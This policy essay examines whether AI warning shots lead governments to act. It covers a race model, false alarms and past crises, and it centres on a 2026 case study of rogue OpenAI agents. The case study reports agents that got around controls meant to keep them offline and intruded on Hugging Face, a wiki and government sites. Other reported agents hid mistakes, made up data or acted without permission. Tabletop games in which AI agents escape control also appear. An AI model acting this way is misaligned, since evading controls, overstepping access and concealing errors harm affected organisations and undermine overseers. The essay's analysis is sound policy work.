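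The most dangerous misdirected response would be to speed up AI development. This could happen because an AI system that did something frightening would also show that it was powerful. *Warning shots*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, recounts that when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Americans saw that they might be falling behind, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled.

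*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this problem as a race between developers. In a simplified version, a developer that leads wins a prize *V* but has a probability *q* of causing a disaster that costs it *D*. If it lets a rival lead, it wins nothing, and the rival causes the same disaster with probability *r*. The advantage of leading is

(*V* − *qD*) − (−*rD*) = *V* + (*r* − *q*)*D*

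If the two developers are equally careful, learning that a disaster would do more harm (a larger *D*) doesn't change their incentive to race, because *D* cancels out of the result. If a developer believes it is the more careful one, a larger *D* gives it more reason to race. For example, with *V* at 10, *q* at 5 percent and *r* at 10 percent, raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 increases the advantage of leading from 15 to 60.

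The result assumes that somebody will build the system anyway. If the alternative is that nobody builds it, the developer compares *V* − *qD* with zero, and at a *D* of 1,000 it would lose 40 by going ahead. The same warning that speeds up a race could therefore support an agreement to stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the related conclusion that a warning shot matters only if it is severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause.

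### Warnings that prove false

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine flu that resembled the 1918 pandemic virus. The US government decided to vaccinate the whole population, and vaccinated more than 40 million people between October and December. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job.

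False alarms are likely when dangerous models are rare, even if the tests are good. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag nine of the ten dangerous ones and about 50 of the 990 safe ones. Only about 15 percent of its warnings would be correct, and an official who had seen five false alarms might well ignore the next warning.

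A successful response can also look like a false alarm. Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the repairs worked or the danger had been exaggerated. Burdensome precautions can cause a backlash even when the danger is obvious. Kaiser Health News found that by September 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, at least 26 US states had passed laws weakening public health powers.

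Officials can reduce the harm of being wrong by starting with steps they can reverse, such as a short suspension of a single model. In 1976, U.S. officials could have stockpiled the swine flu vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread beyond Fort Dix, as some experts advised at the time.

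## A test: the rogue AI agents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI got into other organisations' computer systems without being told to. (An agent is a model that carries out many-step tasks by itself, for example by searching the web and running programs.) In September, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic warned publicly about where the technology was heading. These events are a good test of whether warnings lead to action, because several governments learned of the same danger within about ten weeks and responded differently.

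### The warnings in the order they became public

The July attack on Hugging Face began as a test of hacking skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, looked elsewhere for answers to the test, and obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what that meant. On 26 August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

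On 4 September, outside researchers from the Nightingale Collective and elsewhere revealed the next case, reporting that agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In a statement that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like an ordinary security breach. That is a fair point about the rules, but OpenAI could still have reported the case.

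On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Researchers had given similar warnings when leaving AI companies before, but this time important employees who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Hours earlier, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had wondered in public "if things are moving too fast", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Clark was asking this question for the first time and was unsure of the answer.

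On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases, in which models had tried to hide mistakes, made up data or acted without permission. It promised to disclose such cases more systematically. The company said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The list had grown to 19 cases by 16 October, most from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the last four as critical, but had taken months to discover and disclose them, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

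### When Australia and the United States found out

An OpenAI agent had also entered an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

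Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November show how slowly this news travelled. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

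| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | Up to 54 |
| From OpenAI's record until its email to Services Australia | At least 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 |

If OpenAI had been under a legal duty to report within 15 days, as in California, a deadline running from 12 August would have expired on 27 August, cutting only 14 days from the 92-day delay. The longest delay probably came before the company had recorded the breach. To shorten that, a law would have to make developers monitor their own agents, and the government would still need someone to read the reports.

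On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. The company said the agents had seen only public information. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a crude hack on an Education Department site, which failed. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) gives no dates for OpenAI's notices to individual agencies, so we know only that the federal government had been told by 25 September at the latest. The government had received a general warning in August, when former officials said that autonomous agents might intrude on its systems (DiMolfetta, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, 2026).

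No government appears to have been the first to notice the problem in any of these cases, even on its own websites. Hugging Face, two groups of independent researchers and OpenAI itself found the problems. Governments received warnings only because private organisations went looking and chose to report what they found.

### How Washington responded

Some members of Congress reacted within days. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded answers from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then asked congressional leaders for a vote on the testing bill they had introduced a year earlier, writing that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the havoc rogue agents could cause. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes several efforts in the week after the staff warnings. Two House members, one from each party,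 were founding a caucus to work on federal AI rules. Ted Lieu had privately proposed to Democratic leaders that there be a bipartisan committee on AI if Democrats won the House.

The people who controlled the agenda disagreed. On 13 September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The next day President Trump wrote on social media that AI taking over the world was "a HOAX", and compared the claim to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The House then recessed for six weeks, until after the elections, without voting on any of the main AI safety bills.

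On 29 September Trump hosted technology executives at the White House. He had asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety accord. He posted online a document signed by himself and six industry leaders, including Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. He later commissioned a report on the risks from his council of science advisers. This was some movement from a president who had just called the danger a hoax, but it left decisions about safety with the companies. ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether they kept to the accord.

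On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name covers whatever US law already defines as AI, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, but placed no safety requirements on developers.

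In November, the month Democrats won control of Congress, three House members published the outline of the SAFE AI Act. Neither it nor the older bills had become law by 6 December. Any bill still pending when the old Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The new majority can hold hearings and schedule votes in the House, but a Senate minority can still block a bill and the president can veto it.

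### Australia and the European Union

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Altman about the delay, as Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). On 10 November he announced a new AI safety regulator. It would enforce standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, including security controls throughout a model's development and rapid notice to the government when a model misbehaves. Companies that broke the rules would face fines, but the government had not said how large. It was also unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

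The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned in September, but the one on incident reporting is less firm than the announcement, saying only that the government should "consider" making reports mandatory. The recommendations also include options for a new offence of failing to prevent harmful conduct. The government did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Services Australia, which had overlooked OpenAI's email for a day and a half, helped carry out the review. Without the findings, outsiders can't judge how candidly the government examined its own part.

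Australia's government was already taking a harder line on AI before it learned of the breach, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). The breach gave ministers a vivid national example for a law they were inclined to pass anyway. Australia also has a recent record of carrying out plans that technology companies dislike. Its online safety commissioner has enforced a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 since December 2025.

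The European Union, by contrast, had passed its law in 2024 and could enforce it from August. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the rogue agents, but by 4 December it had used only its mildest power, requesting information.

| Government | Response to the incidents | Did it bind developers on 6 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary accord; bills before Congress | No |
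| Australia | Announcement of a regulator, standards and incident reporting | No; legislation planned for 2027 |
| European Union | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, under a law older than the incidents |

None of the three had enacted a new law binding developers in response to the warnings. Developers were bound only by older rules, mainly the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the general laws California relied on when it sued OpenAI in November. The renaming order also had legal force, but it governed only the terms federal officials used.

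### Did the warnings fail?

The simplest reading is that they did. The intrusions were real, the company responsible called the worst of them a warning shot, and people who build the technology said they were frightened. Most Americans were worried too. If all this can't get a bill to a vote, a smaller and earlier warning has little chance of doing so.

Trump and Johnson had both heard the case for urgent regulation and publicly rejected it, so ignorance does not explain the American response. Explaining the danger to more officials would help persuade those who have not thought about it, but it would help less with a president who suspects the motives of the people raising the alarm. His suspicion has some basis, since companies do sometimes ask for rules that hurt their rivals. But it fits the staff warnings poorly, because an engineer who resigns, or who criticises an employer while still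 working there, has little to gain from regulation.

The voluntary accord may even have made a law less likely. Politicians asked about rogue AI can now point to the accord and its famous signatories, and that may satisfy many voters.

But only 138 days passed between OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and 6 December, and the House was away for six weeks of that time. Even the Exxon Valdez spill took 17 months to produce a law. Solender's examples of bipartisan laws that followed crises include the US gun law of 2022, which Congress passed nearly ten years after the Sandy Hook shooting and a month after another school massacre, in Uvalde, Texas. Five months after Sandy Hook, it would have been too soon to judge the shooting's effect on federal law.

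### Did they work slowly?

The warnings may be building support that will produce laws later. In the United States this might mean more sponsors, more hearings, and a finished bill ready when a president is willing to sign one. The best evidence for this is the new steps people took after the warnings. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote, three other legislators drafted an outline, and Australia moved from a general intention to a specific regulator.

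Other evidence of an effect is weaker than it looks. The FRONTIER Act and the Lieu–Moran shutdown bill were already before the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so their sponsors must have written most of both before they knew whose models had attacked Hugging Face. High public support for safety rules is also weak evidence unless pollsters asked the same question before July. And the Democratic victory probably had more to do with the economy and data centres than with rogue agents.

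It is also hard to tell which warning had the most influence. The Hugging Face attack had been public for seven weeks when the staff spoke out, and Solender credits the staff with reviving the existing bills. Insiders may persuade politicians in a way that a technical incident doesn't, since a legislator who can't assess a report about stolen passwords can still understand a frightened engineer. But the wiki report had come out only four days before the staff spoke out, and more disclosures followed within weeks.

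Even if support is growing, it may grow too slowly. A law that takes ten years to pass does little against a danger that may arrive in three. Downs's issue-attention cycle also predicts that public concern will fade once people see how much they would have to give up to fix the problem.

### Were they too mild to count?

People who put their hope in warning shots can reply that 2026 never tested that hope, because the incidents harmed hardly anybody. Altman said in September that the Hugging Face incident was still the most severe OpenAI had seen. *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) reports that, according to the SEC and the Commerce Department, the agents exposed no private data. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, though he also called the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information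 Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). As at Three Mile Island, there was nothing to photograph. An incident that killed people or emptied bank accounts might have had a very different reception.

This is plausible, and it agrees with what Birkland found about disasters in general. But it can also become an excuse that no evidence could overturn, because advocates can say that any warning governments ignored was too mild. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance how much harm they think would be enough to make governments act.

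Severity also can't be the whole explanation, because agents reached government websites in both Australia and the United States without doing much damage, yet the two leaders reacted in nearly opposite ways. The cases differ in that the agent in Australia took non-public data, but a few statistical files seem unlikely to explain why one leader responded with a new regulator and the other with talk of a "hoax". A likelier reason is that Australia has less to lose by regulating. It has no frontier developer of its own to protect, while the leading American developers are a large part of the US economy and of the country's rivalry with China.

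This reading would also do little to support the assumption that governments will act in time. The most useful warnings come early and do little harm. If governments respond only to a disaster, they will start writing rules when models are more capable and there is less time to enforce them.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

The absence of a US law by December does little to show which reading is right, since it is expected under all three readings. A better indicator is whether the House passes a binding bill on frontier models by 21 December 2027, a deadline that matches the 17 months that followed the Exxon Valdez spill. A House vote is a fairer test than a signed law because the new majority can hold one without the president's consent.

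As an example with invented figures, suppose someone thinks the three readings are equally likely today. They also think that, if no worse incident happens, such a vote has a 70 percent chance of succeeding if the warnings are working slowly, 10 percent if they failed, and 20 percent if they were too mild. If the House passed a bill, the probability that the warnings were working slowly would rise from 33 to 70 percent. If it didn't, that probability would fall to 15 percent, with a 45 percent probability that the warnings failed and 40 percent that they were too mild. Not passing a bill would therefore count heavily against slow progress but would hardly distinguish between the other two readings.

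A successful vote would also need some interpretation. If only Democrats supported the bill, the election might explain the result better than the warnings do. Republican votes would be much stronger evidence that the warnings had an effect, especially if they came from members who cited the incidents and had shown no earlier interest in AI. A rise in public support would also be much stronger evidence if pollsters had asked the same question before July and the rise lasted through some months without a new incident.

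Only a more harmful incident could show whether governments responded weakly because they were failing or because the 2026 incidents were mild. If a more harmful incident led to a law within months, that would suggest the mildness was the reason, but not if leaders called it a hoax too or signed another voluntary accord. Before then, governments can at least record what they expect to do if, say, an agent shuts down a hospital, so that others can later compare their conduct with it.

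The result will come earlier in Australia, where the government plans to legislate in 2027. The bill's scope will matter more than its date. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. A law that covered only products on sale in Australia would not have applied to it.

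## When institutions fail in a crisis

In a crisis breakdown, an institution that works in ordinary times fails because an emergency overloads it. Services Australia was slow to notice OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, even though it was a single message and there was no national emergency. In an AI emergency, the same office might get hundreds of messages, some of them wrong, from people who want an answer within the hour.

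An agency with nobody able to test a model lacks capacity, and would fail even without a crisis. A government that could act but prefers not to lacks political will. In a crisis breakdown, the institution has the staff, the powers and the will to act, but still doesn't deliver. Real failures usually mix these three problems, though each needs a different remedy. For example, if an agency's staff can't reach one another, persuading a minister who already supports action won't help.

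Suppose an office can assess ten incident reports a day and normally receives eight. If an emergency brings 30 a day, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After a week, a new report has 140 others ahead of it and waits two weeks, even though the staff are as competent as before. They could read the most urgent reports first, but only if someone can quickly tell which ones those are.

### How a working agency breaks down

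Institutions can fail in a crisis because no agency has clearly taken the lead. An AI system that spreads through hospital computers could fall to cyber-defence officials, the health department, the AI testers or the intelligence services, and each may wait for another to act. Britain set up a single ministerial committee on resilience in July 2024, according to the UK Government's response to the COVID-19 inquiry, and such a committee can decide who leads. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told a UK Parliament committee that a lead department is still necessary because departments hold the statutory powers. He also warned against concentrating everything in one place.

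Information can also arrive late or be contradictory. During the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough, according to Chatham House. The attack cost the health service £92 million, and an independent researcher stopped it that evening by buying a web domain. In an AI emergency, false reports could add to the confusion. The Alan Turing Institute has warned that people already use AI tools to spread disinformation and incite violence after terror attacks (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*).

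Officials may also have powers they have never practised using. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations, but no government has ever used that part of the act, even during COVID-19. Until someone tries the powers, nobody knows how long drafting the regulations will take or what objections lawyers will raise. The UK Government (2026) has asked for views on a review of the act. The remaining causes are that staff are absent or leaders are busy with another emergency, and both contributed to the American failures described below.

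### COVID-19 tests in early 2020

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a good record of making tests for new diseases. In 2009 it identified a new swine flu virus in mid-April and was shipping test kits by 1 May. When China published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, the CDC again designed its own test and began sending kits to public laboratories in the first week of February.

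Within days, many of the laboratories found that the CDC's test kits gave unreliable results. Investigators later concluded that the CDC had probably contaminated one component during production and had designed another badly. Hospital and university laboratories could have tested patients with tests they had developed themselves, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally let them use. But once the health secretary declared an emergency, they needed the FDA's authorisation first. The CDC had no workaround for its kits until 26 February, and the FDA did not relax its requirement until 29 February.

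South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case at about the same time as the United States. Its officials met test manufacturers on 27 January and authorised the first commercial test on 4 February, using a fast procedure created after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. By the end of February it had tested tens of thousands of people, while the United States had tested a few thousand samples at most. In Seattle, researchers running a flu study tested their samples for the virus without federal approval and found an infected teenager who had not travelled abroad, which meant the virus was already spreading locally.

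Working tests would probably not have stopped the epidemic, since several European countries had them and still suffered severe outbreaks. But American officials lost most of February, when they could have found out where the virus was and isolated people instead of closing whole cities. The CDC had the scientists it needed and wanted to succeed, but the plan relied on one kit from one laboratory, and the emergency procedure made it harder for anyone else to help.

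### Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) dealt with four hurricanes in Florida in 2004. In July of that year, it also brought officials together to rehearse a major hurricane striking New Orleans. The exercise, called Hurricane Pam, predicted flooding across the city and more than 60,000 deaths. FEMA then put off some follow-up work for lack of money.

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on the morning of 29 August 2005. The National Weather Service reported a levee breach soon afterwards, but at 6 p.m. the Department of Homeland Security's operations centre was still telling officials that preliminary reports showed no breach. A FEMA official who flew over the city that evening saw the water coming in and telephoned the agency's director. The next day the homeland security secretary, Michael Chertoff, flew to Atlanta for a meeting on bird flu. He formally activated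 the federal government's special arrangements for a major disaster that evening, about 36 hours after the storm arrived.

After Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, more than a hundred of the city's police officers left their posts. Thousands of people waited at the convention centre without food or water, and FEMA's director said on 1 September that he had only just learned of them. The storm killed nearly 1,400 people, by the National Hurricane Center's revised count. Many of them drowned before any federal help could have reached them, so the slow federal response explains only part of the death toll.

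The Coast Guard, which belonged to the same department as FEMA, rescued more than 33,000 people. It had moved its aircraft and boats out of the storm's path beforehand, and its local commanders could start rescues without waiting for orders. FEMA's job was harder because it had to coordinate state and city governments that were overwhelmed, and part of its failure came from having lost experienced staff. Still, the Coast Guard's success suggests that an agency is less likely to break down if the people nearest the problem already have permission to act.

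### What the 2025 shutdown did

Politicians can also leave an agency short of staff when it may need them. Congress failed to agree on a budget by 1 October 2025, so much of the US government closed for 43 days. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure, planned to keep only 889 of its roughly 2,540 staff working. If the hypothetical office above lost the same share of its staff, it could assess only three or four reports a day, fewer than the eight it receives on an ordinary day.

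A law that protected companies from being sued for sharing information about cyber threats lapsed on the same day as US government funding, and Congress revived it only when the shutdown ended. The parent agency of the AI testing unit now called CAISI also planned to send most of its staff home, though it is unclear how many of the testers stopped work.

CISA kept functioning during the shutdown. On 15 October it ordered federal agencies to secure equipment from the company F5 after state-backed hackers had stolen some of F5's source code. A skeleton staff can handle one urgent problem. Handling two or three at once would be harder, and CISA did not have to do that during the shutdown.

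In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model to carry out much of a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. The company spent the next ten days investigating and alerting victims and the authorities, and finished shortly before the 43-day government shutdown began. If serious incidents are equally likely on any day, one that happened in 2025 had about a 12 percent chance of falling during the shutdown. The chance may be higher for a deliberate attack, because attackers can time it to coincide with a shutdown.

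### Rehearsing an AI emergency

Since no government has yet faced a large AI emergency, the closest evidence comes from games. The American research organisation RAND runs a series called Day After, in which players act as senior officials advising their leader during an invented crisis. RAND's Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number in the hundreds.

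*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held from spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

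The players first got stuck on who was responsible. If it was China, they wanted to mobilise forces to prevent a move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

The groups then found that they could not carry out many of their decisions. They wanted to shut down the infected machines but didn't know which ones were vulnerable, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, or how to reach all the companies involved, some of them abroad. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they needed to give orders. Suggestions for a counterattack ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons,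 which disable electronics over a wide area. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but couldn't agree on whether citizens should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players spent time debating whether this was a national crisis or a routine problem. They had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, and acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. In the second turn, a rival published an equally capable model for anyone to download,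 so pressure on the first developer no longer helped much.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the RAND series, covers ten exercises with 119 participants on a pandemic caused by the accidental escape of an AI-generated virus. Players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on a full-day exercise in spring 2025 co-hosted by Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies are also planning for the political aftermath of a disaster.

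These games are good at finding missing plans. Attribution slowed all four Robot Insurgency groups, from the one made up entirely of current and former officials to the one with a single current or former official among 12 players, so the problem probably doesn't depend on who was playing. Games are much worse at predicting what a government would do. The players had two hours, without the exhaustion or stakes of a real crisis, and the organisers told them in the second turn that an AI was responsible, which real officials might never learn for certain. The designers also chose a scenario in which the agents had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible, which partly explains the difficulty.

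Exercises also help only if somebody acts on the findings. The Hurricane Pam exercise had simulated a flooded New Orleans 13 months before Katrina. In 2019 the US health department ran a simulated flu pandemic called Crimson Contagion, which revealed confusion over which federal agency was in charge. Much of that confusion remained when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

### How ready the United States and Britain are

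Studies of real arrangements have found many of the same gaps as the games. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined whether the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: a model escaping control, a foreign power stealing one, and users getting past a model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. They took their approach from fields such as counterterrorism, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing.

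The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised work on incident response, but CNAS (2025) called it a high-level blueprint that left open who would have the authority to do what. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, says no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. It says of the new incident laws in California, New York and the EU that "reporting is not response". A state emergency office may learn within 24 hours that a model has escaped and still have no procedure for responding.

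The government also has too few AI security specialists for a crisis and no quick way to borrow more, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity*. Hiring usually takes months, and outside experts need security clearances before they can see the evidence. The government could clear a reserve of experts in advance, but most of the best candidates work for AI developers, so it would need rules for emergencies involving a reservist's employer.

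Britain has more testers, but its ministers have few powers to act on what the testers find. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that tracks AI incidents, concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", Whittaker reports in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. Its 34 proposals included powers to make companies share information and to restrict public access to a model, and regular exercises for officials. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that ministers might pull levers and find "that they're not really attached to anything". He presented preparedness as a policy for a world that has already failed to keep dangerous models off the market. Whittlestone has also argued that a government that dislikes regulation can accept preparedness more easily. But preparedness does less to prevent the emergency.

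### Crises that governments handled well

The US government failed to supply tests in February 2020 but helped produce vaccines by December. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March, about nine weeks after China published the virus's genome, and US regulators authorised their first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December. The president and many of the agencies were the same throughout, so general incompetence can't explain the testing failure.

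Much of the work behind the COVID-19 vaccines predated the pandemic. Government scientists studying MERS had learned how to stabilise the protein that the vaccines copy, and existing networks of clinics could start large trials quickly. The US government also backed several vaccines at once and ordered doses before the trials finished, so a delay to one company's candidate did not hold up the rest. It had relied on a single kit for testing. But the vaccine programme had 11 months, and officials facing a model that copies itself from server to server would have far less time, so the testing failure is the closer comparison.

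Bank rescues show that governments can also act within days. On 7 October 2008, the Royal Bank of Scotland was hours from running out of money. The British government announced a rescue package for the banks the next morning and committed £37 billion to three of them within a week. It already had a law for taking over banks, which Parliament had passed that February after a smaller bank, Northern Rock, failed. In the United States, the Federal Reserve used a lending power dating from 1932 to rescue the insurer AIG in a single day. US Treasury officials had written a plan for supporting banks, called "Break the Glass", in April, five months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

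The bank rescues were expensive, people still dispute how well they worked, and the authorities that carried them out had failed to prevent the crisis. But those authorities had money, legal power and staff who already knew the banks. According to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House paper that compares past crises, no international institution yet looks as well prepared for a global AI crisis.

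Chatham House therefore recommends drafting agreements before they are politically possible. American officials had drafted a text for cutting HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before governments adopted such cuts in Kigali in 2016. For AI, Chatham House proposes emergency hotlines between governments, joint response teams drawn from the AI safety institutes, and contingency powers that take effect automatically when an incident meets preset conditions. These powers could include demanding data quickly and temporarily restricting a system, and courts would limit them.

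With automatic triggers, the European players would not have had to debate whether they were in a crisis. But triggers could also misfire, or miss an emergency that nobody foresaw when writing the conditions. A government could limit the harm from a false alarm by having the trigger only convene the responsible officials and require the developer to hand over its logs. A named minister would decide whether to restrict the model. The government would also need to name a deputy in case the minister is away.

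## Governments that are racing

A government with a rehearsed emergency plan may still not use it, because it wants the dangerous model for itself. Governments play four roles in AI that can conflict. They regulate developers and buy models for their offices and armed forces. They also help developers find electricity, building sites and foreign buyers, and they compete with other states whose developers are trying to catch up or stay ahead.

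One department can hold several of these roles at once. The US Commerce Department tests frontier models through CAISSI and also promotes American exports. According to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), when the department renamed the unit in 2025, it also gave it the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could have to decide whether to suspend a model that the department was helping to sell abroad.

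This conflict differs from regulatory capture, because a state that is racing would resist restraint even without lobbying. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and the heads of two other leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, agreed. President Trump resisted the idea the next day, saying he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Industry pressure may still have played a part, since the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes. But rules against capture, such as disclosing meetings with lobbyists, would do little to weaken a president's own desire to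 win the race.

A government can also press a developer to loosen its limits. In February 2026 the US Defense Department told Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

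The department had a reasonable argument that an elected government, rather than a company, should decide how its armed forces use a lawful tool. The dispute was also about how the military would use a model, not whether the model might escape control. But it showed other developers that they could lose more than a contract by refusing the government. Four months later, the government took two Anthropic models offline because foreigners might misuse them. Both actions make sense for a state that wants powerful models for itself but not for its rivals.

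### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has had one agency both promote and regulate an industry before. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the nuclear weapons programme. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors, and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. The AEC was also racing Britain and the Soviet Union, because members of Congress feared those countries would get ahead in nuclear power.

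In June 1956 the AEC's committee of reactor experts concluded that it lacked the information to say that a new type of reactor would be safe at its planned site near Detroit. The AEC issued a construction permit two months later and did not publish the committee's letter. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the committee's reports on licence applications to be public. The reactor partially melted down in October 1966, though nobody was hurt.

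The AEC also withheld bad news. In 1957 it published an estimate that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. By 1965 its researchers had found that an accident at one of the larger reactors then on order could be much worse, but the AEC did not release their work until 1973. After small-scale tests raised doubts about emergency cooling systems in 1971, experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified at public hearings that its safety rules rested on weak evidence.

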